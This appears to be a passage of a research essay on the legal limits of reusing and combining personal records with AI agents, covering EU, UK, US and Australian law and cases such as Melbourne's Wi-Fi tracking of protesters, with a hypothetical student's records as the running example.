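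Police laws in Hesse and Hamburg allowed the police to link previously unconnected databases and search across them, according to JURIST's *German constitutional court declares police use of automated data analysis unconstitutional* (2023). The Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the provisions authorising this analysis to prevent crime were unconstitutional (*Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis*, 2023).

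The court relied on the right to informational self-determination, which in principle lets people decide how others use their personal data. Using police files for a new purpose interferes with that right. The court held that automated analysis of the combined files can interfere further, because it can generate new knowledge about a person. Rules on using data for a new purpose are therefore not enough by themselves. The seriousness of the interference depends on the amount and type of data and the methods of analysis. DW's *German court says police use of crime data tech 'unlawful'* (2023) reports that the court would allow such technology only where there is an "identifiable danger".

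The reasoning fits Ana's records because together they point to her treatment, even without the clinic's notes. A university that checked the purpose of each source separately could miss this.

The judgment has limited legal reach, though. The German constitution binds public bodies, including public universities and their hospitals, so the ruling matters most to them. The ruling affects private employers only indirectly, and courts in other countries do not have to follow it. The threshold of an identifiable danger also reflects the powers of the police, who can search people's homes or arrest them. A registration hold is less severe, so a court might let a university's agent search across a student's records on a lower threshold, such as a documented concern about her.

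The GDPR's definition of processing lists "alignment or combination" alongside collection and storage, so a controller has to justify joining data as it would any other processing. But the GDPR has no general rule that joining data is a serious intrusion. In the Article 6(4) test of whether a new use is compatible with the original purpose, the effects of joining data would count mainly as consequences for the person.

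### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space Regulation (2025) creates an EU-wide system for reusing health records. Most of its rules on reuse apply from March 2029. An organisation that wants data held by hospitals will apply to a public body for a permit and, if it gets one, analyse the data in a secure computing environment. The data will be anonymous or, where the work requires it, pseudonymised. Patients will be able to opt out.

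| Permitted purposes | Prohibited purposes |
|---|---|
| Protecting public and occupational health | Decisions that harm a person or group and have legal, social or economic effects |
| Policy and regulation in health and care | Decisions about job offers, or worse terms for insurance, credit and other services |
| Official statistics on health and care | Advertising and marketing |
| Research and higher education in health and care | Developing harmful products, such as illegal drugs or tobacco |
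| Improving treatment and the delivery of care | Activities that conflict with national ethical rules |

Only public bodies and EU institutions can use the data for public health, policy or official statistics.

Researchers could use this route to study whether students with long-term illnesses leave university more often. The rostering agent could not use it to plan Ana's shifts, because that purpose is not on the permitted list, the data would not carry her name, and the regulation forbids users to re-identify people. The permit system does not replace the GDPR when a university hospital reuses its own records for its own staff, so the compatibility test and Article 9 would still apply to the records of Ana's clinic visits.

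### What Britain changed in 2025

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 moved Britain's compatibility rule into a new Article 8A of the UK GDPR, and the main changes took effect in February 2026. The British text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) keeps almost the same five factors as the EU version. One difference is that controllers now consider the nature of the processing, while the EU version refers to the nature of the data.

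The larger change is a list of new purposes that controllers must treat as compatible. It includes:

- a specified purpose to which the person consents
- research, archiving in the public interest and statistics, with the required safeguards
- making sure that processing follows the data protection principles, or showing that it does
- purposes that meet a condition in Annex 2, a separate list that includes emergencies, crime and safeguarding vulnerable people
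- certain public objectives, where reuse is necessary and another law authorises it

The strongest case for pooling arises when several university offices each hold part of a warning that a student is in danger. The safeguarding condition could let them share what they know without having to show that the new use is compatible with the original purpose. It would not justify searching every student's records for signs of distress, because the processing has to be necessary to protect a vulnerable person. Health data would still need an exception under Article 9.

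A university could argue that comparing two systems to correct duplicate records is a compatible use because it serves the purpose of following the data protection principles, which include accuracy. That argument covers the correction but not later uses of the matched records.

A controller that collected data on the basis of consent normally needs new consent to reuse them, even for research. It can rely on Annex 2 or another law instead only if it cannot reasonably be expected to obtain that consent. Ministers can extend Annex 2's list of compatible purposes without a new Act, by making regulations that Parliament must approve.

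The British changes make little difference to Ana's two examples, tutoring and rostering. Neither is on the list, so a British university would still weigh the five factors and should reach the same results.

### Where the EU's amendments stand

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR on 19 November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). As of early December 2026, the changes are not law.

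Member states soon dropped some of the most disputed changes. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, examined an early compromise text from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments. The text no longer included new definitions of personal data and scientific research, or changes to the structure of the rules on automated decisions.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed negotiating position on 21 October. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council would keep the existing definition of personal data, add standards for pseudonymisation and simplify the rules for AI training.

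The Council and Parliament next have to negotiate a common text. Two weeks before the Council's agreement, Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found the camps in Parliament still far apart. On 17 November an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, listed under *Digitaler Omnibus*, still described the amendments as planned. It covers a study by the European Trade Union Institute, which concludes that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights. Uber drivers, for example, have requested their own data to defend their rights at work. A similar request could show Ana which records the rostering agent had used.

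The Commission's proposal did not change the five factors in Article 6(4). If the final law doesn't change them either, a university that wanted to use records of clinic visits for rostering would face the same test as now.

### What regulators expect of agents

The most detailed guidance on agents comes from Spain's data protection authority. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) dates it to 18 February 2026 and describes it as the first from an EU data protection authority to focus on how agents are built as well as on what they produce. *Autonomous AI Agents and the GDPR* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, recommends treating the guidance as the current benchmark outside Spain too. The guidance does not bind other countries' regulators, but they apply the same GDPR.

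The AEPD starts from the principle that "the use of an AI agent is not a purpose in itself". The controller decides what the agent is for and how much autonomy it has. A university does not need a new legal basis merely because an agent now does the same work with the same data as a member of staff did before. If the agent brings in more data or a new purpose, the university needs a legal basis for the addition. It must also tell people about a new purpose before using their data for it.

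The AEPD warns that an agent's steps may stop serving the original purpose, take in too much data or infer new kinds of facts about people. Its remedies include limiting which tools the agent can call and how often, and filtering both the requests it sends and the data it receives. The ICO warns that agents may reuse information collected for another purpose. It tells organisations to set a purpose for each stage of processing, and not to give an agent data just because they might be useful later.

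The Spanish guidance applies minimisation to each operation within a task. Checking the grammar of an email does not require the recipient's name, and sending the email does not require analysing its content. In Ana's case, the part of the retention agent that counts missed weeks would not need her name, and the part that contacts her would not need her attendance history.

The AEPD also recommends dividing an agent's memory by activity, case and user, as far as the risks require. General knowledge, such as the university's rules on holds, can be available everywhere. A note from Ana's retention case would stay in that case, so an agent choosing students for a placement could not find it. For some activities, the university might turn off lasting memory.

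Dividing the memory may not keep data separate if several agents share a language model. The AEPD points out that the model's logs could then contain prompts about people from every activity. It advises keeping the content of prompts out of those shared logs and recording what is necessary separately for each activity. Otherwise, a shared log could unintentionally combine Ana's clinic and library data.

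Regulators agree that the organisation using an AI agent remains responsible. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that the Dutch authority said this in its February 2026 warning about highly autonomous agents. British regulators wrote in a joint paper that none of them will accept "my agent did it" as a defence, according to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*.

### Can an agent that plans its own steps have a specified purpose?

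National Law Review's *When 'Agentic AI' Meets Data Protection Laws* (2026) argues that agents make the traditional rules limiting data to a stated purpose "meaningless". A controller states its purpose when it collects data, but an agent with an open-ended goal chooses its data and methods as it goes. In the article's example, an agent starts by counting steps from a fitness tracker and later infers burnout or a heart condition. The article also argues that an agent cannot pause mid-task to apply the compatibility test in Article 6(4) of the GDPR.

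Beduschi, a law professor at Exeter, disagrees. In the University of Exeter's *Agentic AI tests the limits of data protection law, study finds*, she says that agents do not make the GDPR obsolete. She says they remain tools, and the people or organisations that deploy them remain responsible. But she accepts that agents can shape how data is processed and make people's rights harder to enforce. She therefore wants documentation, audits, impact assessments and continuing oversight that can adjust or stop an agent. IAPP's *Engineering GDPR compliance in the age of agentic AI* similarly argues that the GDPR's principles remain sound, but that agents expose weaknesses in the routines organisations use to follow them.

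Beduschi's reading of the law is more convincing. Article 5(1)(b) requires the purpose to be specified, but not every step towards it. A human adviser trying to find out why Ana has stopped attending has a purpose, even though the adviser also decides what to look up along the way.

An agent gets data by calling tools, and ordinary software can check each call before returning any data, as UC San Diego's system does with permissions. The claim that an agent can't pause is therefore also weak. The university can decide in advance which records are compatible with which tasks under Article 6(4), and the software can refuse all other requests, so the agent doesn't have to apply the article itself.

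*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that impact assessments assume a controller can identify the risks before deployment, but with agents it is hard to specify which data they will process or why. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) leaves open whether retrieving records to support a model's answer falls within the original purpose. The fitness tracker example is harder still, because the agent had permission to read the data and the new purpose arose from an inference, which a check on each query would not catch.

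According to the National Law Review article, one answer from defenders of the GDPR is to declare a broad objective at the outset. This would defeat the point of the rule, because the compatibility test applies only when the purpose changes. A university that collected everything for "supporting students" could say that its purpose had never changed, so nobody would have to weigh the five factors.

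A purpose is more convincing when it is narrower and technical limits enforce it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that controllers need more than written policies for reviewing an agent's decisions, and must also restrict the scope of its processing by technical means. Some organisations told the ICO that restricting data and tools would make agents much less useful. The scheduling agent, for example, can't plan around Ana's seminar without her timetable. But the university can approve that use in advance, because it can specify what the timetable is for and which fields the agent needs. If it can't specify this for her clinic records, it has no lawful reason to connect them.

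## When American law lets an institution reuse its own records

The GDPR would require Ana's university to compare each new use of her records with the purpose for which it collected them. If the university is in the United States, no general federal law requires a private institution to make that comparison. Federal law usually depends on the kind of record and who holds it. One statute covers students' records, another covers patients' records, and others cover medical information held by employers. These statutes deal much more with disclosure to outsiders than with what an institution's own staff may do with its records.

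### Students' records

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) applies to institutions that receive money under federal education programmes, including grants and loans that students use to pay their fees. It covers every part of the institution. The regulations, in the U.S. Department of Education's *FERPA*, define an education record as one that directly relates to a student and is maintained by the institution or someone acting for it. Ana's grades and log-in times fit this definition. A Wi-Fi log tied to her account probably does too, because a record can be "any information recorded in any way".

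The university normally needs Ana's written consent to disclose an education record, and giving another member of staff access to it can count as disclosure. But it does not need consent if it has determined that the staff member is a school official with "legitimate educational interests" in the record. The regulations don't define that phrase, so each university writes its own criteria and must include them in a yearly notice to students. One university might count only the staff who teach or advise a student, while another might count anyone who needs the record to do their job. Neither has to consider whether the new use fits the record's original purpose.

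The main limit on internal access is a duty to use "reasonable methods" to ensure that school officials see only the records in which they have a legitimate educational interest. A university can use technical controls or a written policy, but if it relies on a policy, it must make sure the policy works. It would struggle to meet this duty if any adviser's agent could open every student's full profile.

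Ana would find it hard to check whether an adviser's agent had opened her file. Universities must keep a log of most disclosures from a student's records, but FERPA exempts disclosures to school officials, so she could not find out from the log.

### Whether a vendor's agent can be a school official

The Federal Register's *Family Educational Rights and Privacy* (2008) describes the changes that brought contractors into the school-official exception. A contractor qualifies if it does work the university would otherwise give to employees, if the university directly controls how it uses and maintains the records, and if it follows FERPA's limits on reuse and further disclosure. It may use the records only for the purpose for which the university disclosed them. A company that runs the retention agent could meet these conditions, but it could not then use Ana's records to build a separate product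 for itself.

FERPA's regulations define a party as "an individual, agency, institution, or organization", so the school official would be the vendor, not its AI agent.

The regulations don't directly address an agent that the university runs itself. The most recent amendments that the Department of Education lists date from December 2011, long before such agents existed. If an adviser asks the agent about Ana, the university can sensibly let the agent open only what the adviser may open. The nightly check is harder because nobody has asked about her, so no particular official's interest can limit the search. The safest course would be to name an official responsible for the nightly run and let the agent open only what that person could justify opening.

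### Emergencies

FERPA also lets a university share records with anyone who needs them to protect someone in a health or safety emergency. The federal health and education departments explain this exception in their *Joint Guidance on the Application of the Family Educational Rights and Privacy* (2019). The university must be able to point to an "articulable and significant threat", which it may infer from accumulated warning signs. It must record the threat and who received the information. If the university had a rational basis for its decision to share the records, the Department of Education will not substitute its own judgment.

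The emergency exception would let a residence office, a tutor and the campus police share what they know about a student who seems to be in immediate danger. It does not cover a possible future emergency whose likelihood is unknown, and it generally does not allow a blanket release of records. A university therefore could not use it to send every student's file to an outside company that looks for signs of distress. But if the company qualified as a school official, or the university's own staff did the search, the university would not need the exception, only a legitimate educational interest under criteria it had written itself.

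### Patients' records

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) led to a federal Privacy Rule for health plans, payment clearing houses and most providers that bill electronically. HHS, the federal health department, explains that a hospital may use a patient's information for treatment, payment and health care operations without asking her permission. Treatment includes coordinating care and referring patients, payment includes billing and checking insurance, and operations include quality improvement, staff training, business planning and some fundraising. The rule permitting these uses was still in force in mid-July 2026, according to eCFR's *Uses and disclosures to carry out treatment, payment, or health care operations*.

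The scheduling agent could therefore search the clinic's calendar for free slots without Ana's consent. She could ask the hospital to restrict how it uses her records, but the hospital would not have to agree. Psychotherapy notes have stronger protection. The hospital needs the patient's authorisation to use them, except for the therapist's own use in treatment and a few other limited uses.

Under the Privacy Rule's minimum-necessary standard, a hospital must also take reasonable steps to use, disclose and request only the information its purpose requires. The National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics (2016), which advises HHS, explains that patients care both whether others share their data and how much they share.

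The standard exempts disclosures between providers for treatment, so a clinic can send Ana's whole record to a specialist who is treating her. The exemption does not cover a hospital's internal uses for treatment, as HHS explains in its answer to a common question about the standard. But the hospital has considerable discretion, and can give doctors and nurses access to entire records if their roles require it.

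According to HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, a hospital must identify which groups of staff need access to which kinds of information, and under what conditions. If a role needs the whole record, its policy must state and justify this. The hospital does not have to review each use.

That arrangement suits a nurse who opens the charts of the patients on her ward. An agent with the same permissions could open every chart in the hospital overnight, and no one would have to review the individual searches. A hospital would do better to define a separate role for each agent. To fill an empty slot, the scheduling agent needs appointment times and the expected length of each treatment, but not Ana's diagnosis. If an outside company runs the agent as the hospital's "business associate", HHS's *Minimum Necessary* also restricts what their contract may authorise.

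HIPAA does not cover a hospital's employment records, even when they contain health information. But if a hospital worker is also a patient there, HIPAA still protects her patient file. HHS's *Employers and Health Information in the Workplace* explains that a provider cannot give a patient's information to her employer without her authorisation, unless another law requires it.

### The boundary between FERPA and HIPAA

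The law that covers Ana's clinic note depends on whether the hospital is treating her on the university's behalf. University hospitals usually treat students as they would any other member of the public, and HIPAA covers those records. If the hospital runs the student health clinic for the university, FERPA covers the students' records instead, though HIPAA can still cover those of other patients. According to the U.S. Departments of Health and Human Services and Education, Ana's library job would not change which law covers a student clinic's note about her care.

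At a student clinic, her note would probably begin as a "treatment record". FERPA doesn't count these as education records as long as the clinic uses them only for treatment and shows them only to people providing it. If the university uses the note for anything else, the note becomes an education record, and the university can then rely on any of FERPA's exceptions to consent, even though the limits on treatment records look stricter than HIPAA.

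One of those is the exception for school officials. The joint guidance confirms that a university may share health information in education records with officials who have a legitimate educational interest. If the criteria in its yearly notice are broad enough, FERPA could let the university give the clinic's note to the retention agent without Ana's consent. State laws on medical confidentiality may still forbid it, and the university's clinicians have their own professional duties.

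Copies of the same note can also come under different laws. If the student clinic sends its note to an outside specialist, HIPAA usually covers the specialist's copy while FERPA still covers the original. If a data lake received both, an agent could not tell from the text which law applies, so the lake would have to label each copy with its source.

### Library shifts and medical files

Whether FERPA covers Ana's shift records depends on why she has the job. If the library hired her because she is a student, for example under a work-study program, her employment records are education records. If anyone could have applied for the job, the records fall outside FERPA only if they concern her exclusively as an employee and "are not available for use for any other purpose". Putting them in a pool that the retention agent can search seems to break the second condition, so pooling could turn an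 employment record into an education record.

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) has stricter rules for medical information that an employer obtains from its staff. The employer must keep it on separate forms, in separate medical files, and treat it as confidential. The text reproduced by Corada allows three exceptions. Managers may learn about necessary work restrictions and accommodations, first-aid staff may learn about a disability that might require emergency treatment, and government investigators may see relevant information. The rule protects all employees, whether or not they have a disability (Great Lakes ADA Center, *Confidentiality Requirements Under the ADA*, 2018).

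The first exception lets an employer lawfully plan around Ana's treatment. If she asks for Tuesday afternoons off as an accommodation, the employer can tell the rostering agent "no shifts on Tuesday afternoons". The agent does not need her diagnosis or the doctor's letter.

In 2011, a member of the public asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the ADA in employment, about some employers that kept health records from employees' personal treatment in the same electronic system as records about their fitness for work. This design closely resembles pooled records. Lawyers at the EEOC (2011) replied that it created "a real possibility" of breaking the law, particularly if anyone with access could see everything. Their letter is informal and does not bind the commission, but its reasoning applies readily to agents.

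An employer may ask current employees about a disability only when the question is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The EEOC's lawyers saw no reason to treat looking up an employee's personal health information in a shared system differently from asking her doctor for it or searching her belongings for evidence of a disability. On that view, the rostering agent could break the rule by opening Ana's clinic record, even if her shifts stayed the same.

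The rule also applies in the other direction. According to the letter, when a hospital treats one of its own employees, the health professional treating her may not view the medical papers she submitted to support an accommodation request. This can make care less convenient, since the papers might help the clinician, but the patient can still bring them herself.

Even a link between personnel and medical files may violate the ADA. King (1999), in *How Strict Is the ADA's Requirement That Medical Information Be Kept Separate*, reports that Christopher Kuczynski, an EEOC lawyer, considered it a breach for a personnel file to mention that further medical information was available to people who needed to know. Kuczynski reasoned that "need to know" is broader than the ADA's exceptions. His view is old and concerned a suspension record, but an overlay platform that shows managers a link to an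 employee's medical file would raise much the same problem.

JD Supra's *Back to the Office* reports that the EEOC's 2026 guidance on working from home allows employers to ask for updated medical documents to support a continuing accommodation, and to consider conflicting evidence such as social media posts. The guidance concerns requests that employees have made, so it gives little support for using an agent to search everyone's records for undisclosed illnesses.

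The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) goes further and generally prohibits employers from requesting or obtaining their workers' genetic information, which includes family medical history. If Ana's clinic note mentions her mother's breast cancer, an agent that opens the note to find an appointment time could obtain genetic information for her employer.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) requires an employer that lawfully holds genetic information to keep it apart from personnel files, including electronic ones. The employer may store it with the confidential medical records it keeps under the ADA. These confidentiality rules do not apply to genetic information that HIPAA protects, so a hospital can keep a patient's family history in her chart.

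### California's test of reasonable expectations

California comes closest to the GDPR's compatibility test. Its privacy agency's current regulations (CPPA, 2026), in effect since 1 January 2026, let a business use personal information only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to a permitted purpose. That purpose must be one the person reasonably expected when the business collected the information, or another disclosed purpose compatible with the context of collection.

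Five things determine what a person can reasonably expect:

- her relationship with the business
- the type, nature and amount of information
- where the business got the information and how it collects or processes it
- how clearly the business explained its purpose
- how apparent the involvement of other companies was to her

To decide whether a new purpose is compatible, the business considers how strongly that purpose is linked to those expectations. The link is strong when a business uses customers' information to repair the service they asked for, much as in the Digi case, and weak when it uses files from a cloud storage service to develop unrelated facial recognition. Even if the purpose is compatible, the business must consider the minimum information it needs, the possible harm to the person and any safeguards. If the purpose fails the test, the business needs the person's consent,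 which she can normally withdraw at any time.

The regulations cover workers as well as customers. A business has further duties when it automates a "significant decision", which includes hiring, pay, promotion, dismissal and the allocation of work. Suppose Ana also drove for a large delivery company in California that tracked her phone to assign orders. The company might notice regular stops at a clinic and give her fewer hours. She would expect it to use her location for deliveries, not to draw conclusions about her health. The CPPA warns that precise location data can reveal health information by showing visits to healthcare providers.

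The same protection probably would not cover her library job, because the California statute generally defines a business as a for-profit organisation above certain thresholds. That definition leaves out public universities and most private ones.

### Which of Ana's records the university could join

The table applies these rules to records at Ana's university. It assumes she has given no special consent and covers state law only where noted.

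| Records | New use | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Grades and log-in times | An adviser's agent looks for students who need tutoring | Allowed, if the university's criteria for school officials cover advising |
| Exam dates | The rostering agent avoids late shifts before exams | Allowed, if the criteria extend to managing student jobs |
| Grades | The library manager decides who gets extra shifts | Hard to justify as an educational interest |
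| Hospital notes under HIPAA | The rostering agent plans shifts | Barred |
| Student clinic notes under FERPA | The retention agent predicts who will leave | Possible under broad criteria, unless state law forbids it |
| Doctor's letter supporting a request for sick leave | Staff add it to a general profile of Ana | Barred by the ADA's separate-file rule |
| Wi-Fi log | The retention agent estimates attendance | Probably allowed under FERPA, with no test against the log's original purpose |

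None of these federal statutes has a general rule about what joining the records reveals. The same adviser could lawfully see both Ana's missed Tuesday shifts and her unopened seminar pages, and the university would not need a separate justification for combining them. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court treated new knowledge from joined police files as a further intrusion, but FERPA has no equivalent rule.

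The rules for health records also do not always cover inferences about health. If the retention agent infers from the Wi-Fi log that Ana visits the hospital every Tuesday, HIPAA does not protect that conclusion, because it did not come from the hospital's patient records. The ADA might apply if a library manager searched the log to find out whether she was ill, since the EEOC's lawyers compared such searches to medical questions. It is much less clear that the ADA would apply if the manager happened to see the same conclusion in a note the agent wrote for an academic adviser.

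The federal Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 requires written agreements for many comparisons of government records. Before agencies cut off a benefit because of a match, they generally have to verify it independently and give the person notice and a chance to contest it. But the law binds only federal agencies and the government bodies that exchange records with them, so it does not stop a private university from matching its own payroll and student records, or from letting an agent place a hold based on an unchecked match.

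### For and against separate rules

Supporters of separate rules can point out that a hospital and a registrar do different work. A doctor who had to weigh five factors before opening a chart would treat patients more slowly. HHS says that the Privacy Rule permits ordinary uses of health information to avoid obstructing care or payment, and that many patients expect those uses.

Firm categories can also be easier to put into software. An engineer can keep an employee's medical file in a separate system with its own permissions, whereas the GDPR's compatibility test requires someone to exercise judgment before the engineer can write a rule. FERPA also has an exception for research. A university can give records to organisations that develop predictive tests or improve teaching on its behalf, if a written agreement limits the use and requires them to destroy the data afterwards. The university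 could use this exception to test whether its dropout forecasts work.

The law is less clear where these categories overlap. The two federal departments wrote guidance, with 27 questions and answers, on how FERPA and HIPAA apply to student health records, partly to address confusion. Staff who misunderstand the law may withhold information that it allows them to share, which was one of the Virginia Tech panel's complaints.

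The more serious weakness is that protection depends on where a fact is held. The law bars the retention agent from reading a note about Ana's treatment if she attends the hospital as a member of the public, but may allow it if the hospital runs the clinic for her university, even if her symptoms are the same. She probably doesn't know which arrangement applies. This mattered less when records were kept in separate systems, because an adviser who wanted the note had to ask the clinic for it. In a pool, the university's own definition of a legitimate educational interest may be the only legal barrier left.

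A university can write that definition more narrowly than FERPA requires. It could keep clinic notes out of advising and require staff to show that students would reasonably expect each new combination of records. Grades and log-in times would still be available for tutoring, and clinicians could still see their patients' notes.

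## How data collected for one purpose came to be used for another

An institution that sets its own limits on reusing data can also loosen them, sometimes without telling the people concerned. In 2024 the University of Melbourne used its Wi-Fi log to discipline protesters, eight years after saying that the log could not identify individuals. Managers at the clothing company H&M kept notes on workers' private lives, and the company used the notes in decisions about those workers' jobs. In England, the health service misinformed its independent advisers about who could see patients' records on its new data platform. The platform's main supplier lobbied to add records that ministers had promised to leave out.

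### The sit-in at the University of Melbourne

The University of Melbourne defended its Wi-Fi tracking in August 2016 after media reports raised privacy concerns. It said it had introduced the technology to improve retention and students' experience, and looked only at aggregate data on how people moved around the campus. It said "there was no way of identifying them individually", and that it would need people's permission if it ever proposed to identify them. Academics warned at the time that the purpose of the tracking could change.

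*Investigation into the use of surveillance by the University of Melbourne* describes the university's response to a protest in May 2024. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), which enforces privacy law for public bodies in the Australian state of Victoria, completed the investigation in August 2025. Protesters had occupied the university's Arts West building and disrupted classes. A safety inspection found overcrowding and obstructed emergency exits, and the university closed the building. On 20 May it ordered everyone inside to leave and warned that those who stayed could face suspension, disciplinary action or referral to the police. The last protesters left on 22 May.

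To find out who had ignored the order, the university joined three sets of records. The Wi-Fi log gave the usernames of people who had connected in the building between 20 and 23 May. The university used these to find the photographs on students' cards. Staff then watched CCTV footage from around the times of the connections and compared the faces with the photographs. No single source could have identified the students, because the log had no faces, the footage had no names and the card photographs did not show where anyone had been.

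The university identified 22 students this way and brought misconduct proceedings against 20 of them. It dismissed one case and gave the other 19 students a "reprimand and caution". It told OVIC that it had never before used Wi-Fi data to locate someone for a misconduct investigation.

The chief information officer authorised the search on 20 May, the same day someone first proposed using the data. The authorisation followed advice from the university's top lawyer, who had information from the manager responsible for information regulation. Most of the discussion was spoken rather than written. The surviving emails show staff looking for clauses in university policies that would allow the search, and giving only superficial attention to the state's rule on reusing data. The university had no surveillance policy that would have required a fuller assessment. The lawyer also overlooked a technical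 fault that had probably prevented people who joined the network since April 2023 from seeing its terms of use.

### Why the Wi-Fi search was unlawful and the CCTV search was not

The Melbourne newspaper The Age reported the tracking in July 2024, and Victoria's privacy deputy commissioner opened an inquiry. State law requires an organisation to take reasonable steps to tell people why it collects their data. The organisation may use the data only for the main purpose of collection or for a few others the law lists. The deputy commissioner found that the university had broken both rules.

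| The university's argument | The deputy commissioner's answer |
|---|---|
| Five documents, including the Wi-Fi terms and the IT policy, told people about the use | Three never mentioned Wi-Fi location data, and the other two were about misuse of the network |
| Investigating misconduct was one of the purposes for which it collected the data | It had never used the data that way, and the purpose was to run a secure network |
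| People would expect the use because of its policies | Finding protesters is too remote from running a network, and the university had said publicly that it would not identify people |
| The search was a necessary part of investigating unlawful activity | The students' conduct could count as unlawful, but the search was out of proportion to it |

She would have expected an on-screen prompt clearly stating that the university might use Wi-Fi data to locate people in any misconduct investigation. The 2016 assurances raised the standard further, because a university that has publicly ruled out a use has to be especially open if it later allows it. Melbourne relied instead on a brief reference in an IT policy.

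The last argument in the table was the university's strongest. The sit-in had affected 814 classes and 16,950 students. The university said that it was hard to identify people accurately from CCTV alone. Without the Wi-Fi log, staff would have had to watch much more footage, which would have intruded on more people and risked mistaking one student for another.

The deputy commissioner accepted that the log was useful and probably saved time, but said that a necessary use also has to be proportionate. In her view, the university's interest in good order did not justify surveillance of people who had simply connected to the campus network. The university also cited trespass and property damage, which are crimes, but it had used the log to pursue misconduct charges instead. She would have reached the same view whether or not the university could have identified the students by other means.

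The CCTV search was lawful because the university had installed the cameras to detect unlawful or antisocial behaviour and to manage its property, and using the footage in a misconduct case was consistent with those purposes. The university had also told students about the cameras.

The ruling therefore favours a method that the university considers more intrusive. The university has a point, since staff used the log to choose which minutes of footage to watch. But the log also lists everyone whose device connected in the building, including people who were there for other reasons, whereas a search of the footage starts with people the cameras recorded staying.

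The deputy commissioner called the breaches serious, which allowed her to issue a compliance notice, a binding order to take specified steps by a deadline. She sent the university a draft notice. The university had already taken some of the steps and promised to complete the rest, so she decided a formal notice was unnecessary, though she remained concerned about the university's practices.

One of those steps was to rewrite the Wi-Fi terms, which now have to say that the university may use the network to locate people, including in misconduct investigations unrelated to their network use. In March 2025 the university began asking all students to accept or decline the new terms. Part of the remedy was thus to tell students about a use that had not been disclosed, but a student who needs the network for her coursework may feel she has little choice but to accept.

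Disclosure alone does not make a future search lawful. OVIC points out that people do not necessarily expect a use just because a notice mentions it. The draft order also required a surveillance policy under which the university would assess whether each proposed search was proportionate. The officials who approved the search in 2024 had not been required to make this assessment.

### Workers at Melbourne and H&M

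The University of Melbourne also looked for employees who had been at the sit-in. It checked their Wi-Fi connections and the CCTV from 15 to 23 May, although it did not order people to leave until 20 May. Its human resources department then asked to search the email accounts of ten employees. The director of enterprise technology asked for more details before the request went to the chief information officer, who approved a search for 16 terms.

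The emails cleared six of the ten. Three of the remaining four received formal written warnings, and the fourth explained in an informal meeting why they had been in the building. Reusing data can therefore help people as well as harm them, though the six might never have come under suspicion without the Wi-Fi log.

OVIC found the use of Wi-Fi data unlawful for staff too. The university's case was weaker for staff because they had allegedly broken an employment agreement, which, unlike the university's regulations, does not have the force of legislation. OVIC held that the email search broke no privacy principle, but criticised how the university had authorised it. By then the protest was no longer urgent, and the university could have taken more care. The difference between the two findings is a little surprising, since an inbox usually reveals far more about a person than a list of Wi-Fi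 connections.

In the best-known European case, Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined H&M €35.3 million in October 2020 over its treatment of several hundred employees at a service centre in Nuremberg. Since at least 2014, managers there had held "welcome back" talks with people returning from holiday or sick leave, and had often written down what they heard, including symptoms and diagnoses. Some also noted family problems and religious beliefs they had learned about in casual conversation.

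Up to 50 managers could read parts of these notes. The company combined the notes with assessments of employees' work to build profiles that it used in decisions about their employment. An employee who explained an absence to a sympathetic manager had no reason to think that dozens of other managers might later read about it.

The notes became known in October 2019, when a configuration error made them visible across the company for several hours and the press reported it. The commissioner ordered H&M to preserve the data, and the company handed over about 60 gigabytes. H&M apologised, paid compensation to employees and introduced new data protection measures.

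### The Royal Free and DeepMind

Testing a new tool can also change the purpose for which a hospital uses its records. In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, began giving the AI company DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. The trust and DeepMind were developing Streams, an app that warns doctors when a patient may have acute kidney injury, a sudden and sometimes fatal loss of kidney function.

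The trust said it was using the records for patients' direct care, for which a hospital can usually rely on implied consent. Fiona Caldicott, who as National Data Guardian advised the health service in England on confidentiality, disagreed. She reasoned that the trust had shared the records to test the app, not to treat the patients in them.

In July 2017 the ICO found that the Royal Free trust had broken data protection law, partly because it had not told patients enough about how their records would be used. The finding was against the trust because it was the data controller, and DeepMind was processing the records on its behalf. The ICO did not fine the trust or make it stop using Streams, but required it to make its arrangements lawful. DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and its rules on patient data.

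### Who could see records on the NHS platform

The NHS Federated Data Platform, which some trusts use to manage waiting lists and discharges, had more formal protections. Powell lists its aims as connecting data held in different places, making data easier to share between NHS organisations, and supporting analysis and planning. Each hospital trust and each integrated care board (a body that plans local services) is the data controller for its own version. NHS England runs a separate national version, and local bodies are supposed to remove names, NHS numbers and other identifying details from the data they send to it.

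At a parliamentary hearing in June 2026, Matt Hennessy, chief data officer for the NHS in Greater Manchester, compared the platform to a bank vault with safety deposit boxes. Each trust or board has its own box, he said, but they all use tools that belong to the vault (Health and Social Care Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

Some records reach NHS England with names attached. They go to a part of the national platform called the National Data Integration Tenant, which holds information such as cancer waiting times and data on "virtual wards". NHS England prepares the data there and removes the identifying details before other parts of the platform use the data.

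A controller that plans a risky use of personal data has to explain in an impact assessment who will have access and how it will protect the data. Under NHS England's assessment for the integration tenant, only NHS staff were to have access to identifiable records. The ICO and Nicola Byrne, by then the National Data Guardian, reviewed the assessment. In June 2026, the National Data Guardian wrote that it had not been aware that some outside contractors also had access. Byrne had learned of their access from media reports, which NHS England's team confirmed.

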